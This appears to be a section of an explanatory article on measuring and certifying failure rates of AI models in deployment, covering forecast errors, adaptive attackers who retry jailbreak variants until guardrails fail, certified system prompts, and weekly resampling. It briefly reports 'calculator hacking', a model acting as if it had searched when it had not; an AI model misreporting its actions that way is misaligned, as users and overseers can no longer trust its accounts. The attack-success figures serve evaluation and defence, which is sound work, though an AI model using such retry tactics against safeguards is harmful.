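The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test software and the production software, not from changes in what users asked.

Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. The typical error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public dataset from 2023–2024, and 1.75 with recent private data. Simulations based on either source are likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

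### Users who respond to the model

People choose their next prompt after seeing how the model responded to the last one. If a wording gets past a guardrail, an attacker can reuse it and share it, so the distribution of attacks depends on the guardrail's weaknesses. In the model with 65,536 inputs, 16 rare errors came to make up half of all requests in this way.

An attacker can defeat a low failure rate just by trying repeatedly. Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 attacks, each in up to 100 variants. About 80% of the attacks eventually got through system prompts from two ordinary optimizers, while at most two of the 30 (7%) got through a prompt certified at a 10% limit.

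Two successes in 30 is encouraging, but the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 20%. The certified prompt also allowed only 58% of harmless texts in the main test, while the other two allowed 88% and 90%. The variants came from a list prepared in advance, so the attacker didn't learn from earlier replies. Jawad and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their guarantee and warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it. When Jones and colleagues forecast a model's worst prompts, they also assume that attackers don't adapt. They suggest that data from a beta test could bring the test closer to real use, but note that this doesn't account for changes over time.

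A tester can still make a statistical claim about adaptive attackers by counting each whole attack as one trial, as Kaur does. The claim covers attackers of the kind tested, with the same number of attempts per attack.

Ordinary users adapt too, but Williams and colleagues found that this mattered less for their forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users, with the same test software. Rates of misbehaviour differed between the two sets by at most a factor of about 2.5. The two models were successive versions in the same product, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold when a model gains major new abilities. Rates also varied considerably while a single model was in use, often more than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. The researchers suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

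### When the system changes

A failure rate belongs to a whole system, including its prompt, tools and settings. In Jawad and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini missed 60% of attacks in one dataset with the starting prompt and 2% with the prompt certified at the 10% limit. Keeping the starting prompt but changing the model to GPT-5.4-mini gave 38%. Whether a company can reuse its old test prompts depends on what has changed:

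| Change | Are the old prompts still usable? | What needs labelling? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software library | Yes | Replies that differ from the old ones |
| Decoding settings, system prompt, tools or model version | Yes, if nobody has tuned on them | All new replies |
| Company policy or other facts | Yes | Replies that the change affects |
| New kinds of users or topics | Only for the old kinds | New prompts and replies |
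| New methods of attack | Only for the old methods | New attacks on the current system |

If a change shouldn't affect a model's replies, comparing its replies before and after may be enough. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token and has a certified failure rate of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. A company moves it to new hardware, runs 1,000 random prompts on both versions and gets the same reply every time. Nobody has to label these replies. At 97.5% confidence, at most 0.37% of prompts get a different reply on the new hardware, so the new failure rate is at most 1.37%, with 95% confidence overall.

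Changes to tools are harder to test, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses for coding agents. They then gave a detector one real run and one simulated run, and it had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the simulator also had the original run, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Guessing would give 50%, so the detector could no longer tell the runs apart.

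### Renewing the claim with fresh samples

Even if the company doesn't change the system, it needs new evidence as the traffic changes. A random sample of this week's conversations contains real users' prompts, which nobody has tuned on, and the current system's replies. If the company labels 300 of these conversations and finds no failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate for this week's traffic is at most 1%.

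A company that repeats this every week makes 52 such claims a year. To be 95% confident that all 52 are true, it must either raise the bound to 2.3% or keep it at 1% and test 692 prompts a week instead of 300.

The bound doesn't apply to next week's conversations, but regular sampling can limit how long a large change goes unnoticed. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, a team that labels 50 random conversations a day has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day. Once the team uses those failures to repair the system, the sample has become part of the tuning, so the team needs a new sample to support a claim about the repaired system.
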